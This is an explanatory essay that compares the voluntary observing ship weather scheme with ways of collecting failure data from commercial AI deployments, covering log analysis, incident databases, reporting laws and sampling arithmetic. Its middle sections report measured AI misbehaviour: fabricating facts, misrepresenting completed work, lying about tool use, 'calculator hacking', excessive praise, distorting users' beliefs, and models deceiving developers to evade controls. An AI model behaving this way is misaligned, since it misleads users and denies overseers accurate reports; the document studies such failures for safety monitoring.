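# Voluntary observing ships as a model for collecting safety data from commercial AI deployments

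## What are voluntary observing ships, and how does the scheme work?

Voluntary observing ships are merchant ships and other working vessels whose officers or instruments report the weather to a national weather service during ordinary voyages. Ships have done this in a common form for more than 150 years, without dedicated crews. Companies might be able to record the failures and near misses of artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly, while customers are using them, as well as in dedicated tests. Nobody seems to have worked out this comparison in print, so each step from ships to AI needs its own argument.

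### Origins

The voluntary observing ship (VOS) scheme goes back to Matthew Fontaine Maury, a US Navy lieutenant. According to OceanOPS, an international centre that tracks ocean observing networks, he was the first to realise the scientific and commercial value of weather information from ships (*International VOS Scheme*). On his initiative, delegates of ten maritime countries met in Brussels in 1853 to discuss a uniform system of observation. A 1990s guide from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes the arrangement as an exchange, in which ships would supply data that would then be used to help shipping. According to WMO's *The Voluntary Observing Ships Scheme* (2015), the delegates at first wanted to learn the climate of the oceans, or at least of the trade routes, so that ships could sail more safely and efficiently. Forecasting came later, when radio let ships send their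 observations ashore during the voyage and let weather offices send warnings back.

Treaty law followed in 1929, when a conference on the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) agreed that ships should be encouraged to do weather work. The current text is regulation 5 in *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The regulation places duties on governments, which undertake to encourage ships to collect weather data, to arrange for some ships to carry tested instruments and report at least four times a day when circumstances permit, and to ask other ships for simpler reports, particularly where shipping is sparse. Governments also promise gale warnings and weather bulletins at least twice daily, and ships pay nothing to send their observations.

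Shipowners do not have to take part. The Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Meteorological Reporting for Ships* (2025) told companies on its register that participation is strongly encouraged but not legally required. A weather service can also turn away a willing ship, and may do so if it is short of money.

### One report, from the bridge to the archive

The main reporting hours for voluntary observing ships are 0000, 0600, 1200 and 1800 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the clock that weather services share), whatever the local time on board. Ships around the world report at the same hours because forecasters want a picture of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

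In the ten minutes before the hour, the officer on watch reads the air temperature and humidity, preferably in the fresh airstream on the windward side of the bridge, measures the sea temperature, and judges cloud, visibility and waves by eye. The officer reads the barometer last, exactly on the hour. Officers record "sea", the waves raised by the local wind, separately from "swell", the waves raised by wind elsewhere, and inexperienced observers find the two hard to tell apart. Under a WMO working rule, waves whose directions differ by 30 degrees or more belong to separate systems. Swell from nearly the same direction as the wind still counts as separate if its period is at least four seconds longer than that of the larger local waves.

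The officer then types the readings into an electronic logbook. The most common one is TurboWin, an open-source program from KNMI, the Dutch weather service. It does the arithmetic that officers once did by hand. Two of its calculations show why a ship's raw readings are not yet usable data.

An anemometer on a moving ship measures the air relative to the ship. To recover the true wind, the program adds the ship's own velocity to the measured one, as vectors:

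true wind = wind relative to the ship + velocity of the ship

A ship steaming north at 15 knots through still air measures a 15-knot wind from dead ahead. Adding the ship's northward velocity to this southward wind gives the true wind speed, which is zero. The calculation is simple, but WMO warns that officers who did it with a hand-drawn diagram often got it wrong.

Barometer readings have to be corrected for height. Pressure falls by roughly 0.12 hectopascals (hPa) for every metre above the water, so a barometer on a bridge 30 metres up reads some 3.6 hPa too low for a chart of sea-level pressure. The bridge's height also varies with the ship's load. A very large tanker can ride as much as 10 metres higher in ballast than fully loaded, which shifts the reading by about 1.2 hPa, while WMO wants the error in the height correction kept within 0.2 hPa. The program therefore requires details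 of the ship's loading as well as the barometer reading. It also calculates the dew point and flags suspicious entries, such as a thirteenth month or a value close to the extremes of the local climate.

Next the program puts the observation into an international code, and the ship sends it ashore by email or through the satellite service Inmarsat-C. The receiving country's weather service pays for any satellite transmission and passes the report to the Global Telecommunication System, the network over which weather services exchange data. Some centres have sent out a new batch of ship reports every 15 minutes. A forecasting centre in Japan can therefore use the noon report of a ship that a German port official recruited.

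A second copy of each observation travels much more slowly. It stays in the ship's logbook until an official collects the file in port. Paper logbooks often had space for intermediate readings, such as the apparent wind and the uncorrected pressure, so that someone ashore could redo the officer's calculations. About every three months, the national services send their records to two global collecting centres, in Germany and the United Kingdom, which make sure the data have passed minimum quality control. According to OceanOPS, the centres then send the data to eight countries, each of which prepares climate summaries for its own part of the ocean.

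The slow route is incomplete. According to WMO's *Ship Observations Team Thirteenth Session* (2025), ships sent about 4.5 million usable reports in real time during 2024, not counting duplicates, but only 11 of the 27 registered countries delivered logbook copies, 3.4 million in total. The software has also been fragile, because more than half of all ship reports passed through TurboWin, whose only developer was due to retire in 2026. The German weather service offered to maintain the program for two or three years while the others looked for a replacement.

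Ships also tend to send fewer than the four reports a day they are asked for. The Hong Kong Observatory's *New classification of Voluntary Observing Ships* gives about 22,600 observations from a fleet of 86 ships in 2021, or some 263 per ship. A ship that reported at every main hour would have sent 1,460. Worldwide, 68 per cent of active ships sent at least 20 reports a month in 2024. Ships spend time in port, and their officers have other work. WMO's guidance on instruments states that the crew member's safety comes before taking, recording or sending the observation.

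About 26 per cent of the fleet now carries automatic weather stations. Some work without human input, while others let an officer add observations of cloud and waves. Canada has gone furthest in automating its fleet. Meteorological Service of Canada's *MANMAR* (2016) records the end of its manual programme in favour of automated ships.

### Three classes of ship

WMO used to sort the ships into as many as ten classes. It now uses three, based on whether a weather service recruited the ship and who supplied its instruments.

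The official term for ships in the fullest class is "operated" by a national weather service, although the service supplies the instruments and a shipping company runs the ship. These ships report the complete list of observations, including sea surface temperature and the recent change in pressure. Weather services also recruit cooperative ships, which use their own instruments. These typically report humidity and waves but leave out sea temperature and pressure change. Independent ships, including some from the container line Maersk, contribute through a third party and have not been recruited by a weather service. Their reports are shorter still but include the essentials of wind, pressure, temperature and visibility.

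The cooperative class replaced an older one, the auxiliary ships. These ships had no certified instruments, but weather services asked them to report anyway, in a reduced code or in plain language, because there were very few observations away from the main shipping lanes. A rough report was better than none, provided that the user knew it was rough. Something similar might suit AI, though this is an inference and no one has tried it. A large company could install standard recording tools, and a small one could send a shorter report from whatever tools it has, as long as the record shows which kind of report it is.

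### Port meteorological officers

The scheme depends on port meteorological officers, who are weather-service officials based ashore. They recruit ships, check their instruments and discuss their reports with the crew. WMO recommends appointing people with experience of the sea. When recruiting, port officers look for ships with a regular route and officers willing to make the observations. WMO listed only 74 port officers and offices, in 22 countries and territories, in its 2025 session report, compared with 2,944 ship stations that had reported during 2024, or about 40 stations per officer or office.

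The port officer spends much of a visit checking the barometer. Most ships carry aneroid barometers, whose error can stay the same for a long time and then suddenly jump. WMO therefore asks for a check against a standard instrument every three months where possible, even when nothing seems wrong. The port officer also brings supplies, explains changes in procedure and answers questions that the ship's officers have left in the remarks column of the logbook.

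Between visits, several large forecasting centres monitor the quality of incoming reports. The UK Met Office does most of this, as WMO noted in 2015, and the results go out every month to the managers of the national programmes and to port officers, who are supposed to act on them. Suppose one ship's pressure readings are 2 hPa too high for weeks. The ship's officers can't tell from the bridge, and the monitoring centre can detect the error but can't board the ship. A port officer can bring a reference barometer to the ship's next port call and correct the error there. Correcting only the archive would leave the ship's later reports wrong.

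Port officers or their colleagues have a second chance to correct mistakes when the logbooks arrive. They check the logbooks soon afterwards and discuss common mistakes with the observers who made them. WMO insists on this because observers who get no feedback become unsure whether they are doing the work properly, lose interest, and make worse observations. The same guide recommends tact, which seems wise when the observers are volunteers.

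An AI scheme would probably need someone in this role too. A central office could notice that one company's failure reports look odd, but to find out why, someone would have to talk to the engineers who produced them and look at how they record failures. This inference is fairly safe because it assumes only that the errors arise where the reports are made, where the central office can't see them.

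### Danger messages

Dangers to navigation come under a different rule, regulation 31 of the same SOLAS chapter. The master (the captain) must send a danger message on meeting dangerous ice, a derelict, a tropical storm or any other direct danger to navigation. The master must also report freezing air with gale-force winds that build up severe ice on the ship, and winds of force 10 or above (about 50 knots) for which nobody has issued a storm warning. The message must go to ships nearby and to the authorities ashore by every means available, and it can take any form, including plain language.

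A master must report force 10 winds if forecasters have given no warning of them; otherwise, IMO only asks governments to encourage a report. This is sensible, since a storm that forecasters have already warned about is less urgent news.

The same ship produces two kinds of record. The noon report is a routine observation, sent on a fixed schedule. The danger message is an event-triggered report, sent only when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Most ships are legally required to send danger messages but send routine observations voluntarily. Some reports fall between these two kinds. The US National Weather Service (2004) asked ships within 300 miles of a named tropical storm to report every three hours instead of every six. After a master has reported a dangerous storm, further observations, hourly if practicable, are desirable under SOLAS but not compulsory.

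A danger message helps the next ship avoid the ice, but a collection of them would be a poor guide to the climate of the North Atlantic because it would include no records from ordinary days.

### The AI terms

Applying this to AI requires a few terms, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose a hospital pays for access to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and uses it to draft the take-home letters that list patients' medicines and doses.

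This is a deployment, meaning an AI system in ordinary use by customers rather than in a test. The provider is the company that develops or serves the model. The deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. The provider may have a log of every word the model wrote but never learn what happened to the patient. The hospital knows the patient but may not know that the provider recently changed the model.

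Now suppose the model writes 50 milligrams where the doctor's notes had 5. The same mistake can lead to an incident or a near miss. If the patient takes the larger dose and falls ill, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. If the pharmacist notices and phones the ward, it is a near miss, an event that could have led to harm but did not.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Here it is the number of letters drafted; for other systems it might be hours or miles. A list of incidents and near misses would look the same whether four wrong doses occurred in 400 letters, which is an alarming rate, or in 400,000, which is a rate a thousand times lower.

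A dedicated test fleet consists of systems run mainly to produce test data. For example, the provider might have a thousand copies of the model write letters for imaginary patients and then grade the results. Test cars with safety drivers are another example, and so were the weather ships that governments stationed at sea to make meteorological observations.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of an AI incident now in use and found that they differ mainly on whether to count harm that did not happen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so it could include the pharmacist's catch. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that lead to harm, so it would leave the catch out. The European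 Union's AI Act is narrower still. Its "serious incident" covers such things as death, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so even the case of the patient who took the dose would qualify only if the illness was serious enough.

California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would probably cover neither patient, because its "critical safety incidents" concern catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control. One kind of incident counts even if nobody is hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage.

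The European and Californian laws set reporting deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the event. In this respect they are much more like the danger message than the noon report.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a dosing mistake that the model repeats in thirty hospitals counts as one incident or thirty, but they leave the question open. Weather services never had to settle this for ships' routine reports. Five ships in one storm send five observations, each with its own time and place, and nobody has to decide how many storms there were when the reports are sent.

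## What safety data do commercial AI deployments produce today?

Suppose again that a language model writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 in a hospital letter. The mistake might appear in the provider's usage logs, a public database of AI incidents, a legally required report or a complaint from the hospital, or it might not be recorded at all. Commercial AI use already generates plenty of data, but separate organisations hold parts of it, and few of them set out to count failures.

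*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who receives usage data from AI products. A developer makes the model, a host runs it on servers, and an application developer builds the product that people use. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. With Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that uses OpenAI's GPT-4, both the app's developer and the host receive usage data, though customers often expect the host to respect their privacy. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and nobody can collect logs from all those machines.

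### Usage logs

Providers are well placed to count failures because their logs contain both failures and successes. But the logs are difficult for people to review, because users type personal and commercial secrets into chatbots and send millions of messages every day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets around both problems by having a language model read the logs.

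Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a model answers the same question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups similar embeddings. A model reads some examples from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio arranges the thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst might learn how many conversations were about discharge letters without seeing the letters.

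The model has instructions to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation or describes a group. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any finished description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output. Whether these safeguards are enough is still an open question, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) deals with ways to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

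Clio sorts conversations by topic accurately and cheaply. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, it put 94 per cent under the right broad heading, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But when Clio groups conversations by the task the user wanted done, a letter with the wrong dose lands in the same group as a letter with the right one. Clio also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

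For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. It found a network of accounts this way that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. They had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

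Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and published a run of studies with it. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, where earlier editions had relied on seven-day samples. The timing is similar to a ship's fixed reporting hours. But the Index records what people use Claude for. It shows that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, but not how many of the answers were wrong. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) did use Claude's own assessments to estimate how successful it was at its tasks.

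Other studies come closer to measuring failures. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations, found that roughly 6 per cent sought personal guidance, and compared how often Claude gave excessive praise on different subjects. Another Anthropic study, of more than 1.5 million conversations, looked for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs or actions. Tech Digest reports that it found distorted beliefs in one conversation in 1,300 and distorted actions in one in 6,000. Anthropic also found that potentially disempowering conversations were becoming more common.

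These are proper rates, since they divide a count of failures by exposure, but they measure worrying text rather than harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect psychological risk factors in chatbot replies, warns that a detection is not evidence that any individual user came to harm. A provider normally can't see what the user did after the chat ended.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers choose the questions for studies of Claude conversations. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They received descriptions and percentages, but not the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

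The pilot also exposed a weakness that matters a good deal for failure reporting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise even in those where nothing went wrong. The descriptions also exaggerate, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withdrew one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic advises using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and using the groups only for a sense of what each category contains. The privacy protections did better, as researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users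 from the results and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

OpenAI has published the figures that most resemble a set of weather observations, almost as a by-product of testing a forecasting method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave by taking real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. They then measured the real rates after release to check the forecasts.

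They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The sampling was uniform, so a dull exchange had the same chance of selection as a disastrous one. A failure classifier, meaning a program that labels recorded AI activity as a failure or not, then checked the model's last reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The classifier was itself an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. Some of the measured rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

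| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |

In "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product. Even a test that starts from real conversations can miss by that much, which is a good reason to measure in ordinary use as well. The gaps between the two columns call for some caution,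 because the rate in a typical category varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models.

None of this data would include the hospital's letter. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out corporate accounts, temporary chats, anything with an attached file, and traffic from the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software calls the model. Anthropic's pilot also excluded business and API customers. Very rare failures are also likely to be missed, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Outsiders see the totals only when the company chooses to publish them.

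### Public databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor depend on somebody noticing harm and reporting it. The OECD monitor searches reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, runs a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, which is an advantage over company logs. But its editors often know no more about the cause of an incident than the journalist who reported it. A count of news stories also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how much the systems were used. Near misses qualify for the database, but few newspapers would run a story about a pharmacist who phoned a ward and had a letter corrected. Sorting the incidents by type is also difficult, because the database hosts several classification schemes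 and nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

Sean McGregor, who started work on the database in late 2018, expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames liability for the companies' silence. If a company writes a frank engineering account of how its product hurt someone, a court may order the company to hand it over, and the account could help the plaintiff's case. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Companies do keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without mentioning harm.

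Governments have collected and shared information about software security flaws for decades, and most people accept that everyone benefits. Collecting records of harm, by contrast, means a political fight, because those records could cost powerful companies money in court. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and broaden the scope later. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability.

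His explanation is based on long experience, not a survey of companies, but it is plausible and fits the fact that the database still depends on news stories and volunteers. The advice to companies is less satisfying. Following it could well make each company's products safer without adding to the shared record, because other companies would never see the details.

### Legal duties

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The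 Paypers, 2026). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a limit of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

These laws mostly don't cover near misses, though the two state laws include a clause on models that deceive their developers. In both states, even the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that stopped the thieves in time would therefore have nothing to report under the theft heading.

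*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which preceded California's law, recommended adverse event reporting on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every substantial harm, and that regulators need to learn which harms arise in practice. The law mainly covers catastrophes, but the report's reasoning also applies to harms such as a wrong drug dose.

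Stein and colleagues list Article 72 of the EU AI Act as a requirement to report metrics after a product goes on the market, whether or not a serious incident has occurred, which makes it less like a danger message. In principle, regulators could build a routine report on it, though this is an inference from the kind of duty it is. The metrics would also be hard to compare if each company defined its own.

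Incident reporting is less developed elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define terms ranging from "vulnerability" to "adverse event" and provide a route to federal reporting, initially voluntary. According to McGregor, no one has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale. A report may therefore reach an official but not the other developers who could learn from it.

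### User reports and donated conversations

People report many failures that automated monitors do not detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Complainants may be customers, employees or people who have never used the product. They usually complain to the deployer or the provider, who does not have to tell anyone else.

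People can report only what they notice, which is a serious limit. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures look plausible and become a normal part of the work before anyone recognises them as hazards. A reader may not notice, for example, that a dose of 50 milligrams should have been 5. They also argue that repeated good experiences can make people rely on a system more than they should. Their perspective article offers no measurements, but if they are right, complaints could fall as trust grows, even if the failure rate stays the same.

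OpenAI can find problems without waiting for users to complain. AI judges search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. This should help to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, but it is a poor way to count failures, because the mood of a user who happily accepts a wrong answer doesn't worsen.

Researchers without access to company logs can study conversations that users have agreed to release. The best-known collection is WildChat, which holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consenting to the publication of their transcripts with identifying details removed. Anyone can read these transcripts, whereas even Anthropic's research partners could not read users' conversations with Claude.

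People who give their chats to WildChat in exchange for free access may differ from ordinary customers, and their chats are now old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how much this matters. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own logs. For 95 per cent of the predictions, the estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The rates ranged over a factor of ten thousand, so WildChat can be used to separate common failures from rare ones, but it could easily miss a doubling in a failure rate.

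It does much worse for agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools. In the six categories most relevant to such work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. Anthropic had the same problem when some questions that worked well in its partners' tests on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

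### Noon reports and danger messages

OpenAI's random sample is the nearest equivalent to a ship's noon report. It records conversations whether or not anything went wrong, and it includes the denominator needed to calculate rates. Anthropic's rates from large samples of conversations are also routine data of this kind. WildChat, too, includes conversations whether or not they went badly, but it is more like a historical archive than a current report.

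Reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 73 are the equivalent of a ship's danger messages, because a serious event triggers them and the law requires them within a short deadline. However, a ship's master must warn nearby ships as well as the authorities ashore, while these reports go to an authority. Events also trigger user complaints and entries in the public databases, though the people who write the database entries seldom witnessed the incident themselves.

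Even OpenAI's figures fall short of the ships' scheme, because they were published in a research paper rather than every six hours, sorted into the company's own categories, and graded by one of its own models. Anthropic already samples every day, and OpenAI has a list of failures to look for. Combining daily sampling with such a list looks like a modest engineering job, though that is an inference from two separate projects. Persuading competitors to use the same list and send their results to a common centre would probably be much harder.

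## Why does it matter that ships report in good weather too?

Voluntary observing ships report at fixed hours whatever the weather, so many of their reports describe ordinary conditions. Forecasters still need these reports. According to the National Weather Service's *Observing Handbook No. 1* (2010), meteorologists could not draw lines of equal pressure over the sea without ship reports, and the computer models start from the data for 0000 and 1200 UTC. Climate researchers need the reports of ordinary conditions too, because they have to divide the number of gale reports by the total number of reports to find out how often gales occur.

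Most records of AI failures lack that total, because nobody writes a report about the letters that gave the right dose.

### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports that an incident collection can expect depends on three things:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × probability that someone reports a failure

Reports can therefore rise because people use AI more, because the systems got worse, or because people became more diligent about reporting. Nobody can tell which from the count alone. Take two hypothetical services:

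| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 1 million |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that someone reports a failure | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Reports | 50 | 10 |
| Reports per million tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Failures per million tasks | 10 | 100 |

Service A has five times as many reports as Service B, yet B fails ten times as often per task. Publishing the number of tasks would help, but B would still look only twice as bad as A. The rest of the gap would stay hidden because B's users seldom report anything. This gives companies an incentive to make their complaint forms hard to find, since fewer reports make their records look better.

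A routine sample doesn't depend on users complaining, because reviewers pick tasks at random and check every one they pick. Reviewers may still miss some failures in those tasks.

The chance that a failure reaches a public database is probably small. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters it must pass. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70 per cent of the cases reaching each filter passed it, about 12 per cent would pass all six.

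Some failures also get into incident databases much more easily than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points to a bias towards acute and alarming events. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a distinct event that anyone could report.

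California is one of the few places where a public database of AI incidents can be checked against better records, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report collisions to the state within ten days and declare their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's records with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on the news. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays in the news raised it only to 0.2. Some mismatch is expected, because the database is meant to include some crashes outside California and tends to miss minor ones. But with a correlation this low, a busy month in the database is almost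 no guide to whether the state had a busy month.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) nevertheless treats a rise in raw incident counts as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the ability to make systems safe. It cites 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but does not divide these counts by the amount of use, which also grew enormously.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are counted per vehicle-mile. Their incident index, which combines database entries, lawsuits and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, grew 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, while their usage index grew about 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by roughly 80 per cent, even though the number of incidents rose.

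This is better evidence than a raw count, but it doesn't establish that AI became safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that people report a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and in the formula a falling chance of reporting has the same effect as a falling failure rate. That chance would have had to fall by about four-fifths in two years to explain the whole decline. That seems like a lot, but nobody has measured how likely people are to report an incident.

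### Extra reports in a storm

Ships sometimes send more than four reports a day. Besides the three-hourly reports near named storms, the National Weather Service asks for extra ones when the wind reaches 48 knots or the weather is much worse than forecast.

The extra reports that ships send near hurricanes help forecasters but would mislead anyone who simply averaged all the reports. Suppose a ship spends three days in ordinary weather, reporting every six hours, and one day near a hurricane, reporting every three. It sends 12 ordinary reports and 8 hurricane reports, so 40 per cent of its reports come from near the hurricane, where it spent 25 per cent of its time. Counting each three-hourly report as half a report brings the hurricane's share back to 25 per cent.

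An AI company could do the same, although this is an inference from the ships. Suppose customers give an AI system a million tasks, and a program flags 10,000 of them as suspicious, perhaps because the user complained. Reviewers check 1,000 flagged tasks, chosen at random, and find 200 failures. They also check 1,000 random unflagged tasks and find 2 failures. Each result has to be scaled up to the group it came from:

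flagged: 10,000 × 200/1,000 = 2,000 failures

unflagged: 990,000 × 2/1,000 = 1,980 failures

The estimated total is 3,980 failures, or about four per thousand tasks. Without the weighting, 202 failures in 2,000 reviews would suggest a failure rate of 10 per cent, about 25 times too high. A company that checked only the flagged tasks would miss half of the failures.

The figure of 1,980 is very uncertain, however, because it depends on only two failures that the reviewers found, each standing for 990 that nobody looked at. If they had found one, the estimate would have been 990, and with three it would have been 2,970.

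A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far chance could have skewed the reviewers' estimate. They would have about a one in 40 chance of finding two or more failures if the true rate were 0.24 per thousand unflagged tasks, and the same chance of finding two or fewer if it were 7.2 per thousand. Across 990,000 unflagged tasks, those rates give a range of roughly 240 to 7,150 failures. The equivalent range for the flagged tasks is only about 1,750 to 2,260.

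Checking more unflagged tasks would narrow the range, but slowly. If the reviewers checked 10,000 and found 20 failures, the estimate would still be 1,980, with a range of about 1,210 to 3,060. The company could instead divide its original 2,000 reviews differently. Under a standard rule in survey sampling, each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size multiplied by the spread of results within it. By that rule, about 1,830 of the 2,000 reviews would go to unflagged tasks.

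A safety team might well object to this advice, because those 1,830 reviews would find about four failures, while the same effort spent on flagged tasks would find more than 360. The rule gives the best estimate of the total, but engineers who want to fix problems need examples to study. An even split looks like a reasonable compromise, provided that the company records how it chose each task, because nobody can work out the weights afterwards without that record.

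### Estimating exposure from outside

Outsiders can't draw such a sample, because the provider and the deployer hold the logs. Two of the 2026 papers try to work with only public information. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, co-wrote both.

Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst start with a precise question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and sees which grew faster. If exposure grew, the label is "escalating" when harm per unit of exposure also grew and "mitigating" when it fell. If exposure shrank, the label is "concentrating" when harm per unit grew and "receding" when it fell. If the evidence is too poor, the analyst declares the question unclassifiable. An advantage of comparing two periods is that reporting bias cancels out, provided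 it stays constant.

Their main case concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimated that there were 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, based on user numbers, market shares and an OpenAI statement that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's published results on how often its models gave undesired replies, and estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

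Harm therefore grew 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which makes the problem look six times worse. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, but with only 59 per cent probability, against 32 per cent for unclassifiable and 10 per cent for escalating.

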